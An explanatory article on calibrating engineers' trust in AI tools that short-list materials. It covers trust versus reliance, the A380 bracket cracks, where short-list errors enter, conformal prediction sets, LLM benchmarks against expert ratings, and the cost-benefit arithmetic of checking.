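# How engineers decide how far to trust an AI tool that short-lists design options

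## What a short-listing tool does and what calibrated trust means

Engineers who design a product have to choose its materials, its components and the processes that will make it. *Selection strategies for materials and processes* (Ashby, Bréchet and colleagues, 2004) puts the options at tens of thousands of materials and many hundreds of processes. A knowledge-based recommender is software that matches a design problem to stored engineering knowledge (rules, past cases, documents, or a database of linked facts known as a knowledge graph) and proposes a short-list of a few candidates, usually in ranked order. The engineer then has to decide how far to rely on the list and how much of it to check.

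The running example is an engineer designing a metal bracket that has to carry a load. She enters the load, the space available, the temperature range, a weight limit and a target price, and asks the tool for alloys. The tool returns a ranked list of five, with reasons, and she must approve one.

### What the tool settles and what the engineer settles

Mike Ashby, a Cambridge engineer, teaches materials selection as four steps: translation, screening, ranking and documentation (*Material selection*, 2025). Translation turns the design's needs into constraints (strong enough, able to tolerate 250 °C) and objectives (as light as possible, as cheap as possible). Screening removes every material that fails a constraint, and ranking orders the rest. Documentation means researching in depth the few that remain.

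Ranking usually uses an index that depends on what the part does. For example, a rod of length L that must carry a pull F without yielding has mass m = A·L·ρ, where A is its cross-sectional area and ρ is the density of the material. The stress F/A must not exceed the yield strength σ, so the smallest permissible area is F/σ, and the mass becomes m = L·F·(ρ/σ). Length and load are fixed, so the material with the largest index, σ/ρ, makes the lightest rod.

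If the part has to be stiff instead of strong, the index changes again, to E/ρ for a rod in tension and √E/ρ for a beam in bending, where E is the stiffness of the material. With typical handbook values, steel and aluminium score almost the same on E/ρ, but aluminium scores about 1.7 times as high as steel on √E/ρ. A tool that treats a bracket in bending as a rod in tension will therefore rank the metals wrongly even if every number in its database is right.

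In traditional selection software, the engineer does the translating herself. Newer tools do more of the work. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), which collects projects from a 2025 hackathon on language models in materials science and chemistry, includes one called MaterialMind. It searches technical literature, generates candidate materials and ranks them, explaining the trade-offs and citing sources by page. The ranking combines scores for performance, stability, cost and availability, using weights the engineer sets.

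In the bracket case, the tool selects five alloys from thousands, puts them in order, and shows evidence for each. The list can include an unsuitable alloy (an inclusion error) or leave out a better one (an omission error). The engineer decides what the bracket has to do, which candidate to take forward, which checks to run first, and whether to reject the whole list. Checks take time and money, so she will not run every check on all five alloys.

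### Why the answer comes late

It may take years to find out whether she chose well. The Airbus A380's wing cracks, a case that didn't involve AI, give an idea of how long. Each set of A380 wings has about 4,000 small brackets, called rib feet, that fasten the wing's skin to the ribs inside. Inspectors found the first cracked brackets during an unscheduled look inside a wing, according to EASA's *AD No.: 2012-0013* (2012), an order from the European aviation safety regulator. Airbus attributed the cracks partly to the aluminium alloy chosen for some of the brackets and to a type of bolt that overstressed the metal, according to Claims Journal's *Factory, Design Flaws Caused A380 Cracks* (2012).

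Six months later Airbus's head of programmes gave a slightly different list of causes, citing the material, distortion at extreme low temperatures, and stresses from assembly. Airbus switched the brackets from alloy 7449 to alloy 7010. AINonline's *Airbus Aims To Put A380 Wing Crack Problem Behind It* (2012) reported that the company had by then booked €264 million in charges to modify the aircraft due for delivery that year. Shortly before he left the top job at Airbus to run its parent company, Tom Enders said that Airbus "found out the wrong way we didn't know everything".

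Twelve years later, inspectors were finding more and more cracks in the 7449 brackets of older aircraft. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2024-0087* (2024) attributes them to the alloy's tendency to crack when hydrogen from the surroundings makes it brittle. The main driver appeared to be long periods parked on the ground in certain conditions. An engineer writing requirements for a wing bracket thinks first of flight loads and can easily leave out time spent parked. Comparing the alloy's strength with the load would not have caught the problem.

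### Trust is a belief, reliance is an action

Researchers distinguish trust, which is the engineer's belief about how well the tool will perform, from reliance, which is what she does with its output. In everyday speech, using the tool's output is also called trusting it.

The distinction owes most to Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automatic systems. They define trust as an attitude: a person expects an agent, human or machine, to help her reach her goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and she is exposed if it goes badly. They place it in a chain that they take from social psychology. Beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. (Strictly, that puts trust one step after belief. For a short-list the difference rarely matters, and "belief" is the plainer word.)

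Circumstances often lead people to rely on a system more or less than they trust it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and mean to use it but have no time to engage it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option available. Similarly, an engineer with little faith in the tool may approve its top alloy for a bracket because the drawing is due on Friday. A colleague who thinks highly of the same tool may reject its first choice because her supplier cannot heat-treat it.

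A high trust score on a questionnaire is weak evidence that someone would catch a bad alloy on the short list. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately.

Reliance also comes in degrees, as Lee and See concede. An engineer can approve the top alloy without checking it, approve it only after a tensile test, or use the five listed alloys as a starting point for her own search.

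### Calibrated trust

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. Their second property, resolution, is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. For example, someone with poor resolution trusts a tool that is right 95% of the time barely more than one that is right 60% of the time.

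Trust in a short-listing tool can also be more or less specific. An engineer whose trust has high functional specificity judges each of the tool's functions separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool gets yield strength right for 98 alloys in 100 and resistance to cracking in salt air right for 70. An engineer who concludes that the tool is right about 84% of the time has the correct average, but that figure is wrong for both functions. She will re-measure strengths that hardly need it and accept corrosion ratings without the checks they need.

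We have reason to expect that sort of unevenness. Ashby and colleagues point out that density and thermal conductivity are numbers, while corrosion resistance is only graded, for example as poor, adequate or good, and some attributes exist only in text and images. The A380 brackets failed on an attribute closer to the graded kind.

Lee and See also want trust to change with the situation, which they call temporal specificity. A tool whose records come mostly from room-temperature tests deserves less trust when someone asks it about a bracket for a liquid-hydrogen tank.

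Engineers can't calibrate their trust in the tool without evidence of where it is weak on each task, and that evidence may not exist. Law has a similar problem. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) found that New York's rules and guidelines on AI call for error rates that nobody has measured.

### Misuse, disuse and the two rates

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the two ways of going wrong misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, much of which they attributed to false alarms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

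Those people were supervising machines in operation. The terms have narrower meanings when applied to advice. Over-reliance now means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output. The engineer over-relies if she approves a short-listed alloy that will crack, and under-relies if she rejects one that would have worked and buys a heavier one instead.

Measuring this takes two rates, which Williams states compactly for lawyers and which carry over unchanged:

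- the share of correct outputs that the person accepts
- the share of incorrect outputs that the person rejects

Judging whether an engineer's trust is calibrated requires measuring both how often they accept correct outputs and how often they reject incorrect ones. An engineer who approves everything scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, and one who rejects everything gets the reverse.

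An agreement rate measures how often a person accepts the tool's recommendations, but not whether they accept the right ones. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) has a worked example that is easy to adapt to brackets. The tool recommends one alloy for each of ten brackets, and seven of the ten are suitable. Engineers A and B each accept seven recommendations and reject three, so both have an agreement rate of 70%, even if one of them accepted more of the suitable alloys than the other.

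| | Tool's alloy is suitable (7 cases) | Tool's alloy is unsuitable (3 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer accepts | A: 7, B: 4 | A: 0, B: 3 |
| Engineer rejects | A: 0, B: 3 | A: 3, B: 0 |

Suppose a tool recommends ten alloys, seven of them suitable, and engineers A and B each accept seven. A accepts all the suitable alloys and rejects the three unsuitable ones, so A is right in all ten cases. B accepts four of the suitable alloys and all three unsuitable ones, so B is right in only four. Someone who accepted 70% of the recommendations at random would be right 58% of the time on average, compared with 70% for someone who accepted them all. A reviewer who cannot tell good recommendations from bad therefore makes the result worse by rejecting some of them.

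Schoeffer and colleagues also apply "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to totals, so a person who accepts more than seven of the ten over-relies. By that definition B does neither, despite three bad approvals and three needless rejections. The case-by-case definitions are safer because they count those errors. The example is also simplified, because it assumes a choice between two options, where rejecting the wrong one yields the right one. An engineer who rejects a bad alloy still has to choose from the other four, or from the thousands that the tool left out.

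The two rates don't account for what the engineer would have chosen without the tool. If she would have picked the same alloy unaided, we can't tell from her acceptance how she judged the tool. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again, and they count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI given that the AI and human recommendations disagree.

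That is straightforward in a laboratory, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that in practice people often make no independent decision before they use the AI. An engineer may ask for a short-list because she has no candidate design yet.

### Why a bracket is not a labelling task

Many experiments on AI advice use tasks like judging the sentiment of a tweet, where there is one question, the experimenter knows the answer, and the participant can learn it within seconds. Choosing an alloy differs in all three ways.

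Material selection involves several objectives at once, and the best material can change with the objective even when the constraints stay the same. In Ashby's teaching example of a motorcyclist's visor, the best material for the toughest visor is the one with the highest fracture toughness, while the best for the cheapest visor is the one with the lowest cost. There is also no answer key. When Grandi (2024) tested language models on design scenarios in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection*, the models' answers were compared with preferences collected from experts. Agreement with experts is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that an answer is right.

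Benk and Sokol (2026) object to calibration itself in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that matching trust to trustworthiness assumes that someone can tell which outputs were correct, and that the goals and options are already fixed. They call such problems "small-world", as opposed to "large-world" problems, in which people are still working out what they want and what the options are. Their example is a hiker who follows an AI's correct advice about the shortest path and gets hurt on it in a storm. An engineering equivalent would be a tool that correctly identifies the lightest alloy for a bracket when the bracket's actual problem is something other than weight.

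The objection is a good one, but the two rates are still useful, and Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-specified problems. The bracket decision includes some of these. A test laboratory can determine whether an alloy carries the specified load at −50 °C, so "correct" has a plain meaning there. But nobody can say whether it is the best alloy until someone sets the weights on mass, cost and life. The rates therefore work for judging whether a candidate meets the stated requirements, but not well for judging whether those requirements were the right ones.

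*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a way to test recommendations when there is no known answer to check them against. The test measures how well a recommendation holds up when the question is repeated, the options are reordered, detail is added, and the situation is changed to a related one. In all seven models tested, recommendations that held up better also had more agreement among independent human judges, and the association was significant in six. The prompts covered general topics and offered two options each, so the method's value for alloys is unproven. A tool could also do well on the test by consistently recommending the wrong alloy.

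Late feedback also exposes over-reliance more often than under-reliance. A bad alloy that the engineer approves may eventually crack, but a good alloy that she rejects never goes into a bracket, so outside an experiment there is almost no evidence that she was wrong to reject it.

Finally, a named person is responsible for the bracket. Airbus's head of programmes in 2012, who had managed the British side of the A380 programme while the wing was in development, told reporters that "my fingerprints are all over the A380 wing". Participants in most experiments have no comparable responsibility. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay users or crowd workers. Unlike them, an engineer who has to sign for a design has a reason to check the tool's short list. She may also have a reason to reject a sound candidate that she could not defend if it failed.

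## How the short-list is made and which errors checking can find

A knowledge-based recommender typically takes six steps to narrow thousands of alloys to the five an engineer sees for her bracket. It encodes the requirements, filters out candidates that break a hard constraint, retrieves what its sources contain about the rest, scores and ranks them, cuts the ranking to a few, and attaches reasons. Real tools merge some of these steps or change their order, and a language model may do several at once. A mistake at almost any step can cause an inclusion error, where an unsuitable alloy makes the list, or an omission error, where a suitable one is left off. The engineer can find inclusion errors by checking the five alloys, but those checks can't reveal omissions.

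### Three ways to store the knowledge

The oldest tools rely on written rules or on an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. In *An Ontology-Driven Recommender System for Engineering Projects*, Mehrpoor (2018) built an ontology-based tool that recommends documents rather than materials. It describes an engineer's work context in the ontology's terms and looks for documents that match. Mehrpoor tested it on a student project to design a car and found that it gave better access to information than the methods already in use. Anyone who knows the field can read and correct an ontology, but the tool can't use a relation that nobody wrote down.

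A knowledge graph stores facts as links, for example between a part and its steel, or between that steel and turning on a lathe. *Integrating Factual and Normative Industrial Knowledge via Constraint-Aware Graph Attention* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a knowledge graph to recommend machining plans for aerospace parts, with data on 115 parts and 507 plans. The graph connects a part to plans through the materials, features and operations it shares with other parts. The system learns its ranking from past pairings of parts and plans.

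The main measure was Recall@1, the share of the correct plans in the test data that the system ranked first, which was 0.91. A plan counted as correct if the records linked it to the part, so a better plan that nobody had tried would count as a mistake. Even so, the test was more thorough than most. Of the six earlier systems in the comparison, one had evidence from a single target part, another from a single case study, and a third from 13 users.

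In the newest tools, a language model searches documents and writes the list itself. The hackathon project MaterialMind works this way, and *From Knowledge to Action* reports document retrieval in over a third of its 88 projects. These tools can handle wording that no rule covers, and they can use a new document as soon as someone adds it.

The approaches are also merging. In another project from the hackathon, a language model infers links between materials and applications, validates them and adds them to a knowledge graph. A wrong link that passes validation stays in the graph and is available to every later search.

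### Where the errors enter

| Step | Error | How an unsuitable alloy gets in | How a good alloy drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode requirements | A requirement is missing or too strict | Nobody entered the time the aircraft spends parked | Someone copied a 250 °C limit from a hotter part |
| Filter | A property value is wrong | The database overstates its strength | The database understates its strength |
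| Retrieve | The knowledge is stale | A supplier has changed the heat treatment | The alloy came out after the last update |
| Score and rank | The weights are not the engineer's | A low price makes up for poor corrosion resistance | A light alloy falls to eighth because it costs more |
| Cut | The list is too short | (none) | The best alloy is sixth and the list stops at five |

A gap in the requirements affects every later step. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design (2026)* illustrates how much can depend on unstated assumptions. In 30 trials, a language model proposed a robot design directly, and the researchers could not verify any of the designs as feasible under the engineering model they had chosen for that case. This doesn't prove that all 30 would have failed. The researchers also found that different reasonable modelling choices substantially changed which designs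 counted as feasible or optimal. They propose having the language model write out an explicit engineering model first, so that an engineer can correct its assumptions before any software optimises the design.

The filter is the clearest example of why the direction of an error matters. Suppose the bracket needs a yield strength of at least 300 MPa, and someone has swapped two digits in the database. An alloy of 230 MPa listed as 320 passes the filter and may reach the short-list, where a tensile test will reveal the error. But if an alloy of 320 MPa is listed as 230, the filter removes it and the engineer never sees it.

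Some tools use soft rules instead of strict filters. Chen and colleagues use four kinds of process rule, which cover whether an operation suits the material, the required precision and the shape being cut, and whether the operations come in a workable order. Their system turns each rule into a strength between −1 and +1 that raises or lowers the influence of a link in the graph. A plan that breaks a rule should rank lower, but it can still reach the list. Soft rules make it less likely that one bad entry eliminates a good plan, but more likely that a bad plan gets through. They are also hard to set. When Chen and colleagues removed the mechanism that adjusts the rules to their context, the system did worse than with no rules at all.

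*RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for designing rocket thrust chambers that takes the stricter approach. The system keeps hard constraints, such as thermal limits and structural margins, separate from the objectives used to compare designs, and it rejects any candidate that fails any stage of verification.

RocketAgent also guards against outdated inputs. When an engineer approves a change to the operating point, for instance, the system marks the results that depended on the old value and blocks any simulation that would use a superseded file. The blocking worked as expected in three controlled scenarios. It covers only the data inside one project, so it will miss a supplier's new heat treatment unless someone records the change.

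At the ranking step, the weights can decide the winner even if every value is right. Suppose alloy A scores 0.9 for performance and 0.4 for cost, and alloy B scores 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 on performance and 0.3 on cost, A wins 0.75 to 0.66. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, B wins 0.72 to 0.60. MaterialMind lets the engineer set the weights, but this helps only if she knows what she wants and doesn't simply accept the defaults.

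Language models can also make a ranking error unrelated to engineering, by favouring candidates for their position in the input. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization (2026)* tested how well openly available models chose which material to test next from a fixed pool, using four sets of past data. The models repeatedly beat random choice, even when the researchers hid the names of the properties. A standard statistical method still did better on most of the tasks when it could choose from the whole pool. The order of the candidates affected the results, and some models had a substantial bias towards certain positions. An engineer can check for this bias by shuffling the candidates and running the ranking again.

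The tool gives its reasons last, and they don't change the list. A page citation lets the engineer compare an alloy's stated strength with its source, so a wrong value is easy to find. (Whether reasons make people better at catching errors is a separate question.) But reasons for the five listed alloys don't help the engineer check the thousands that the tool dropped.

### What checks on the listed alloys can find

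Suppose the database holds 1,000 alloys and 20 of them are suitable for the bracket. The short-list has five alloys, four of them suitable. If the engineer tests all five thoroughly, she finds the unsuitable one. But she learns nothing about the 16 suitable alloys missing from the list, which matters if one of them is better than her four.

More tests on the five listed alloys can't reveal whether the tool left out a better one. The results would be the same even if an unlisted alloy in the database were lighter, cheaper and tougher than all five.

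Checking does not find every inclusion error either. A test exposes only the weakness it tests for, and if the engineer bases her tests on the same requirements the tool used, her tests will have the same gaps as the tool.

Checks can indirectly reveal that an alloy is missing from the short-list. If a tensile test shows that one recorded strength is wrong, the engineer may suspect the data source, correct it and run the search again. She may also notice that an alloy she has used for years isn't there, and ask why. In both cases she finds the omission by looking outside the list. A second search costs money, and memory is incomplete. Mehrpoor notes that companies often rely on experienced staff to recall similar projects, and that those people forget or leave.

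If all five alloys fail, another alloy might still work. RocketAgent was designed by He and colleagues to distinguish an unsuccessful search from proof that a design is physically impossible. In their main test case, the search for a workable cooling system failed, but the system found feasible designs after an engineer authorised a different operating point. The original requirements had caused the failure, so testing more candidates against them would have wasted effort.

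### How far models' choices differed from experts'

The main benchmark for language models on material selection is a 2024 study by Grandi and four colleagues. They asked professionals to rate nine material categories, from steel and titanium to wood and glass, on a scale from 0 to 10 in 16 scenarios. Each scenario paired one of four products (a kitchen utensil grip, a spacecraft component, an underwater component or a sports helmet) with one of four criteria (light weight, heat resistance, corrosion resistance or high strength), which gave 144 combinations of scenario and material. The 136 people with experience of selecting materials gave 10,544 ratings, about 73 per combination. Three language models then rated the same combinations (GPT-4, Mixtral, and MechGPT, which its developers had tuned on texts about the mechanics of materials).

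The models' ratings differed from the experts' by about 3 points on average, but part of that gap exists because the experts often disagreed. The measure compares a model's rating with each expert's rating separately, so even a model that always gave the experts' average would have shown a sizeable error.

The models tended to rate materials higher than the experts did, by a little under half a standard deviation with the simplest prompt. Their ratings also varied too little with the job. Mixtral, for example, gave titanium a 9 in nearly every scenario. GPT-4's largest errors included rating rubber-like elastomers 6.2 points too high for a lightweight kitchen grip, wood 5.5 points too high for a lightweight underwater component, and steel 4.6 points too low for a lightweight helmet.

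Overrating like this would cause inclusion errors on a short-list. A fixed preference for titanium could also cause omissions by pushing a cheaper, adequate material off the list.

Reasoning and searching did not reliably help. In Grandi's study, asking the models to explain their reasoning before rating increased the average error from 3.07 to 3.37. *Evaluating the Role of Model Size in Agentic AI* (Ying, Grandi and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to test Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, with and without a Wikipedia search tool. The models that searched had the largest absolute error of any method. They did much better on a measure that lets overrating and underrating cancel out, which is a reason to be wary of that measure. Larger models were not reliably closer to the experts, and one mid-sized model gave no usable answer in 94% of its runs with search. The models again gave higher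 ratings than the professionals did.

A follow-up paper, *Aligning Agents With Experts in Material Selection* (Ying, Grandi and colleagues, 2026), tested models that reason before they answer. These came closer to the experts than the earlier models had when they rated all the materials in one prompt. The versions with search tools did worse.

GPT-4 and Qwen 2.5 are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the 3-point gap can't be taken as a current figure. The benchmark also has limits that better models won't remove. *MSEval* (Jain, Grandi and colleagues, 2024), the paper that published the ratings as a dataset, points out that the nine categories are broad and don't show differences between aluminium alloys, so a model could match the experts perfectly and still be unable to choose between 7449 and 7010 for a wing bracket.

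Some newer tests don't use human ratings as their reference. *From Blind Guess to Informed Judgment (2026)* evaluates small models that score materials, and its reference answer is the average of six scores from two "teacher" models. Agreement with that reference shows how closely a small model matches the teachers' scores, including any tendency to overrate.

### Being right once and being right every time

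An average score also doesn't show how much a tool's answers vary from one run to the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for 18 recent models in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their questions are general, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and none is an engineering task. They also built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

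The test has 136 families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers used six runs of each question to work out how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors occurred at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and half from questions it got right on only some runs.

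A simple check is to run the same query several times and look for alloys that appear in some lists but not others. This can reveal alloys missing from the original list, which testing the original five can't. It won't reveal an alloy that the tool leaves out every time, though rewording the brief may catch some of those. When one of the 12 best models made an error in a family of four variants, it usually did so on only one of them.

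Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers they analysed came from errors in visual perception, which is a reason to be careful with tools that read drawings or scanned charts. Small error rates also add up within a single list. If a list gives five properties for each of five alloys, and each of the 25 values has an independent 98% chance of being right, all 25 will be right only about 60% of the time.

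### How long the list should be

A longer list can reduce omissions. The top ten alloys in a ranking include the top five, so the longer list contains every suitable alloy in the shorter one. But it also gives the engineer more to check and more chances to approve something unsuitable. A fixed length doesn't suit a mixture of jobs, since a routine bracket may need two candidates and an unusual one ten.

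Conformal prediction lets the length vary. A conformal prediction set is a list built to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate that the user will accept. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version, which has four steps:

1. Collect n past cases with known right answers, none of which the model saw in training.
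2. Give each case a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from small to large and take number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, list every option whose own score, 1 − p, is at or below the threshold.

With 99 past brackets and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the tool lists every alloy to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.08. The list might contain only one alloy for a routine bracket, if the model gives that alloy a probability of 0.95, but it could contain eight or nine for an unusual bracket, if the model spreads its probability across many alloys.

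The guarantee assumes that the new bracket is like the old ones. The score of its right alloy is then equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. At least 90 of those places are at or below the threshold, so the right alloy has at least a 90% chance of being on the list.

Here, "like the old ones" means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probabilities, a property statisticians call exchangeability. A bracket for a liquid-hydrogen tank breaks that assumption if all the past brackets worked at room temperature. The method also needs enough past cases. At α = 0.05, a firm with fewer than 19 of them gets a list of every alloy in the database.

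The 90% is an average over cases, and Hullman and colleagues warn that people misread it as applying to the particular list in front of them. Suppose nine in ten brackets are for indoor use, and their lists contain the right alloy 95% of the time. The rest are for marine use, and their lists contain the right alloy only 45% of the time, but the overall figure is still 90%.

Records of past material selections show which alloy someone chose and perhaps whether it cracked, but not which alloy was best. A tool calibrated on those choices is guaranteed only to produce lists that usually contain what engineers would have chosen. If engineers habitually overlooked a better alloy, the lists may omit it too and still meet that guarantee.

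Standard prediction sets assume that the outcome is the same whatever the user does, but the life of a bracket depends on the alloy the engineer picks. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions (2026)* describes a method that builds a separate set of possible outcomes for each action, then picks the action with the best worst case. For the bracket, the method would produce a range of service lives for each alloy and pick the alloy whose shortest plausible life is longest.

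A stronger guarantee that the right answer is on the list requires a longer list. In *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings (2025)*, the lists grew markedly as the required coverage (the share of cases in which the list contains the right answer) increased. Better models reached the same coverage with shorter lists.

How much the extra length matters depends on who reads the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification (2025)* simulates two extreme readers: an expert who always picks the right answer if it is on the list, and a guesser who picks an item at random. Suppose a list of five contains the right answer 90% of the time and a list of ten contains it 95% of the time. Moving to the longer list raises the expert's success rate from 90% to 95% and cuts the guesser's from 18% to 9.5%. Real engineers fall between the two, and unlike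 the simulated expert, they spend time or money on every check.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for lists of varying length. In its preregistered randomised trial, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length sets that had the same coverage guarantee. This was presumably because the length of conformal sets varied with difficulty, so people could tell from a long list that the prediction was uncertain. The trial used general classification tasks with known answers, so it is only indirect evidence about engineers choosing alloys.

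Conformal sets don't show which items are more credible, as Hullman and colleagues point out, so a tool that shows only the set leaves out its own ranking. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification (2025)* cites earlier findings that large sets may confuse people or slow them down.

That paper proposes starting from the person's own list and having the AI refine it. The aim is to add right answers the person missed without losing those she already had. For the bracket, the engineer would write down the alloys she has in mind, and the tool would look for others she had overlooked. This method directly addresses omissions, including her own, but it works only if she already has candidates.

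## What checking costs and when it pays

Most checks on a short-listed alloy will find nothing wrong, and every one of them costs time or money. Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the alloy has an error of the kind the check looks for
- d, the chance that the check finds the error if it is there
- L, the loss if the error gets through
- c, the cost of the check

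If the engineer skips the check, her expected loss is p·L. If she makes it, the check costs c and an error gets through only if the check misses it, so her expected loss is c + p·(1 − d)·L. Checking is worthwhile when this is less than p·L, which simplifies to p·d·L > c. That means the error rate p must be above the break-even rate of c/(d·L).

Suppose, with invented figures, that checking the bracket's alloy costs €400 and finds 90% of errors, and that a bad alloy costs €30,000 in scrapped parts and redesign. The check breaks even when the tool's first choice is unsuitable about 1.5% of the time, which is 400/(0.9 × 30,000). If the error rate is 8%, the check saves €2,160 on average, more than its €400 cost. If the rate is 1%, the check saves only €270 on average, so the engineer does better to skip it.

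In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed a version of this rule for inspecting incoming parts at factories. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) explains that the tipping point is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is below that, inspection doesn't pay, and if it is above, the factory should inspect every part. Deming's formula is the break-even rate for an inspection that catches every defect (d = 1).

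Real checks miss some problems, and the A380 brackets show how much a check's value depends on d, its chance of finding the problem. Airbus took €264 million in charges, so a €400 check with a 90% chance of finding the problem would pay for itself even at an error rate of two in a million. But a simple strength test had almost no chance of finding the alloy's tendency to crack. A check isn't worth making when d is close to zero, however unreliable the tool is.

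Correcting an error found by a check also costs money. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. If she finds an error, she bears the cost of redoing the work. For the bracket, L should therefore be the loss minus the cost of replacing the alloy in time. If that replacement costs €2,000, the break-even rate rises from 1.5% to 1.6%.

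The model also shows why two similar engineers may behave very differently. At an error rate of 1.5%, a check that finds 90% of errors saves €405 on average, just more than the €400 it costs. A colleague whose check finds 85% would save only €383 and so should skip it.

The engineer's department may not bear the whole loss. Suppose €5,000 of the €30,000 would fall on her department and the rest on other parts of the firm. Her department's break-even error rate is then 8.9%. At an error rate of 8%, skipping the check saves her department money but costs the firm as a whole €1,760 on average. Huang and colleagues prove that rational choices like this can leave an institution worse off than it was before its workers had AI.

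### Choosing among checks

An engineer can usually run several checks, which detect different errors. The figures below, also invented, split the 8% into three kinds of error.

| Check | Error it looks for | p | d | L | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the strength with the cited source | Wrong value in the database | 3% | 0.80 | €30,000 | €720 | €30 |
| Call the supplier | Heat treatment not available | 1% | 0.95 | €5,000 | €48 | €20 |
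| Salt-air test | Cracking in service | 4% | 0.90 | €30,000 | €1,080 | €1,500 |

The salt-air test checks for the most likely error and has the largest expected saving, but it costs more than that saving. It would be worth its cost if the loss were €60,000.

If the budget is too small for every check that pays, the order of the checks matters. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, for teams of AI agents, the best policy when all checks cost the same is to start with the check that reduces error most and work down. When costs differ, a sensible equivalent is to rank the checks by saving per euro spent, which is €24 for looking up the source, €2.40 for the phone call and €0.72 for the salt-air test.

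A cheap check can also show whether an expensive one is needed. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), which deals with checking the reasoning of language models, derives a policy with two thresholds. Let w be the chance that the alloy is suitable, judging by the cheap check. The engineer then has three options:

- approve the alloy, at an expected cost of (1 − w) × €30,000
- reject it, at an expected cost of w × €4,000, if rejecting a good alloy means paying €4,000 more for a heavier one
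- run the €400 test, which for simplicity always gives the right answer

The test is the cheapest option when w is between 10% and 98.7%. If w is lower, she should reject the alloy without testing it, and if w is higher, she should approve it without testing it.

These checks are all-or-nothing, but an engineer reading test reports can stop after five minutes or carry on for an hour. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice with a formula from search theory. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find one. Measure the loss avoided by finding an error in minutes too. Another minute of reading is then worthwhile if the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by the loss avoided, is more than one minute. The engineer should therefore stop once the chance that an undetected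 error remains has fallen to κ divided by the loss avoided.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a missed error wastes 600 minutes and repairing one takes 10, so the reader should stop when the chance of a remaining error is 5/590, or 0.85%. Reaching that point takes about 4 minutes if the tool is wrong 2% of the time, 12 minutes at 10% and 18 minutes at 30%. The chance that an error gets through is 0.85% in all three cases. A more accurate tool therefore saves time but doesn't make the result more reliable, until it is accurate enough that checking is no longer worth the time. Faster checking does make the result more reliable, because the reader keeps going until the chance of a remaining error is lower.

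The exact result depends on the search formula, and Lijo finds that it breaks down under other assumptions about how quickly people find errors.

### Whether the tool saves time

Checking an AI tool's suggestions can be worthwhile even if using the tool wasn't. Suppose an engineer needs 12 hours to search for an alloy by hand and 4 hours for a full check of the one she picks, 16 hours in all. With the tool, she skips the search but has to screen five candidates before running the same full check on one. If screening takes an hour per candidate, the job takes 9 hours and she saves 7. If it takes three hours per candidate, the job takes 19 hours and she loses 3.

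The full check takes the same time either way, so the tool saves time only if screening the list is quicker than the search it replaces. For five candidates and a 12-hour search, the break-even is 2.4 hours of screening per candidate. This assumes that the list always contains a usable alloy. If one list in five doesn't, she will still have to do the 12-hour search for that list, which adds an average of 2.4 hours per list and cuts the 7-hour saving to 4.6 hours.

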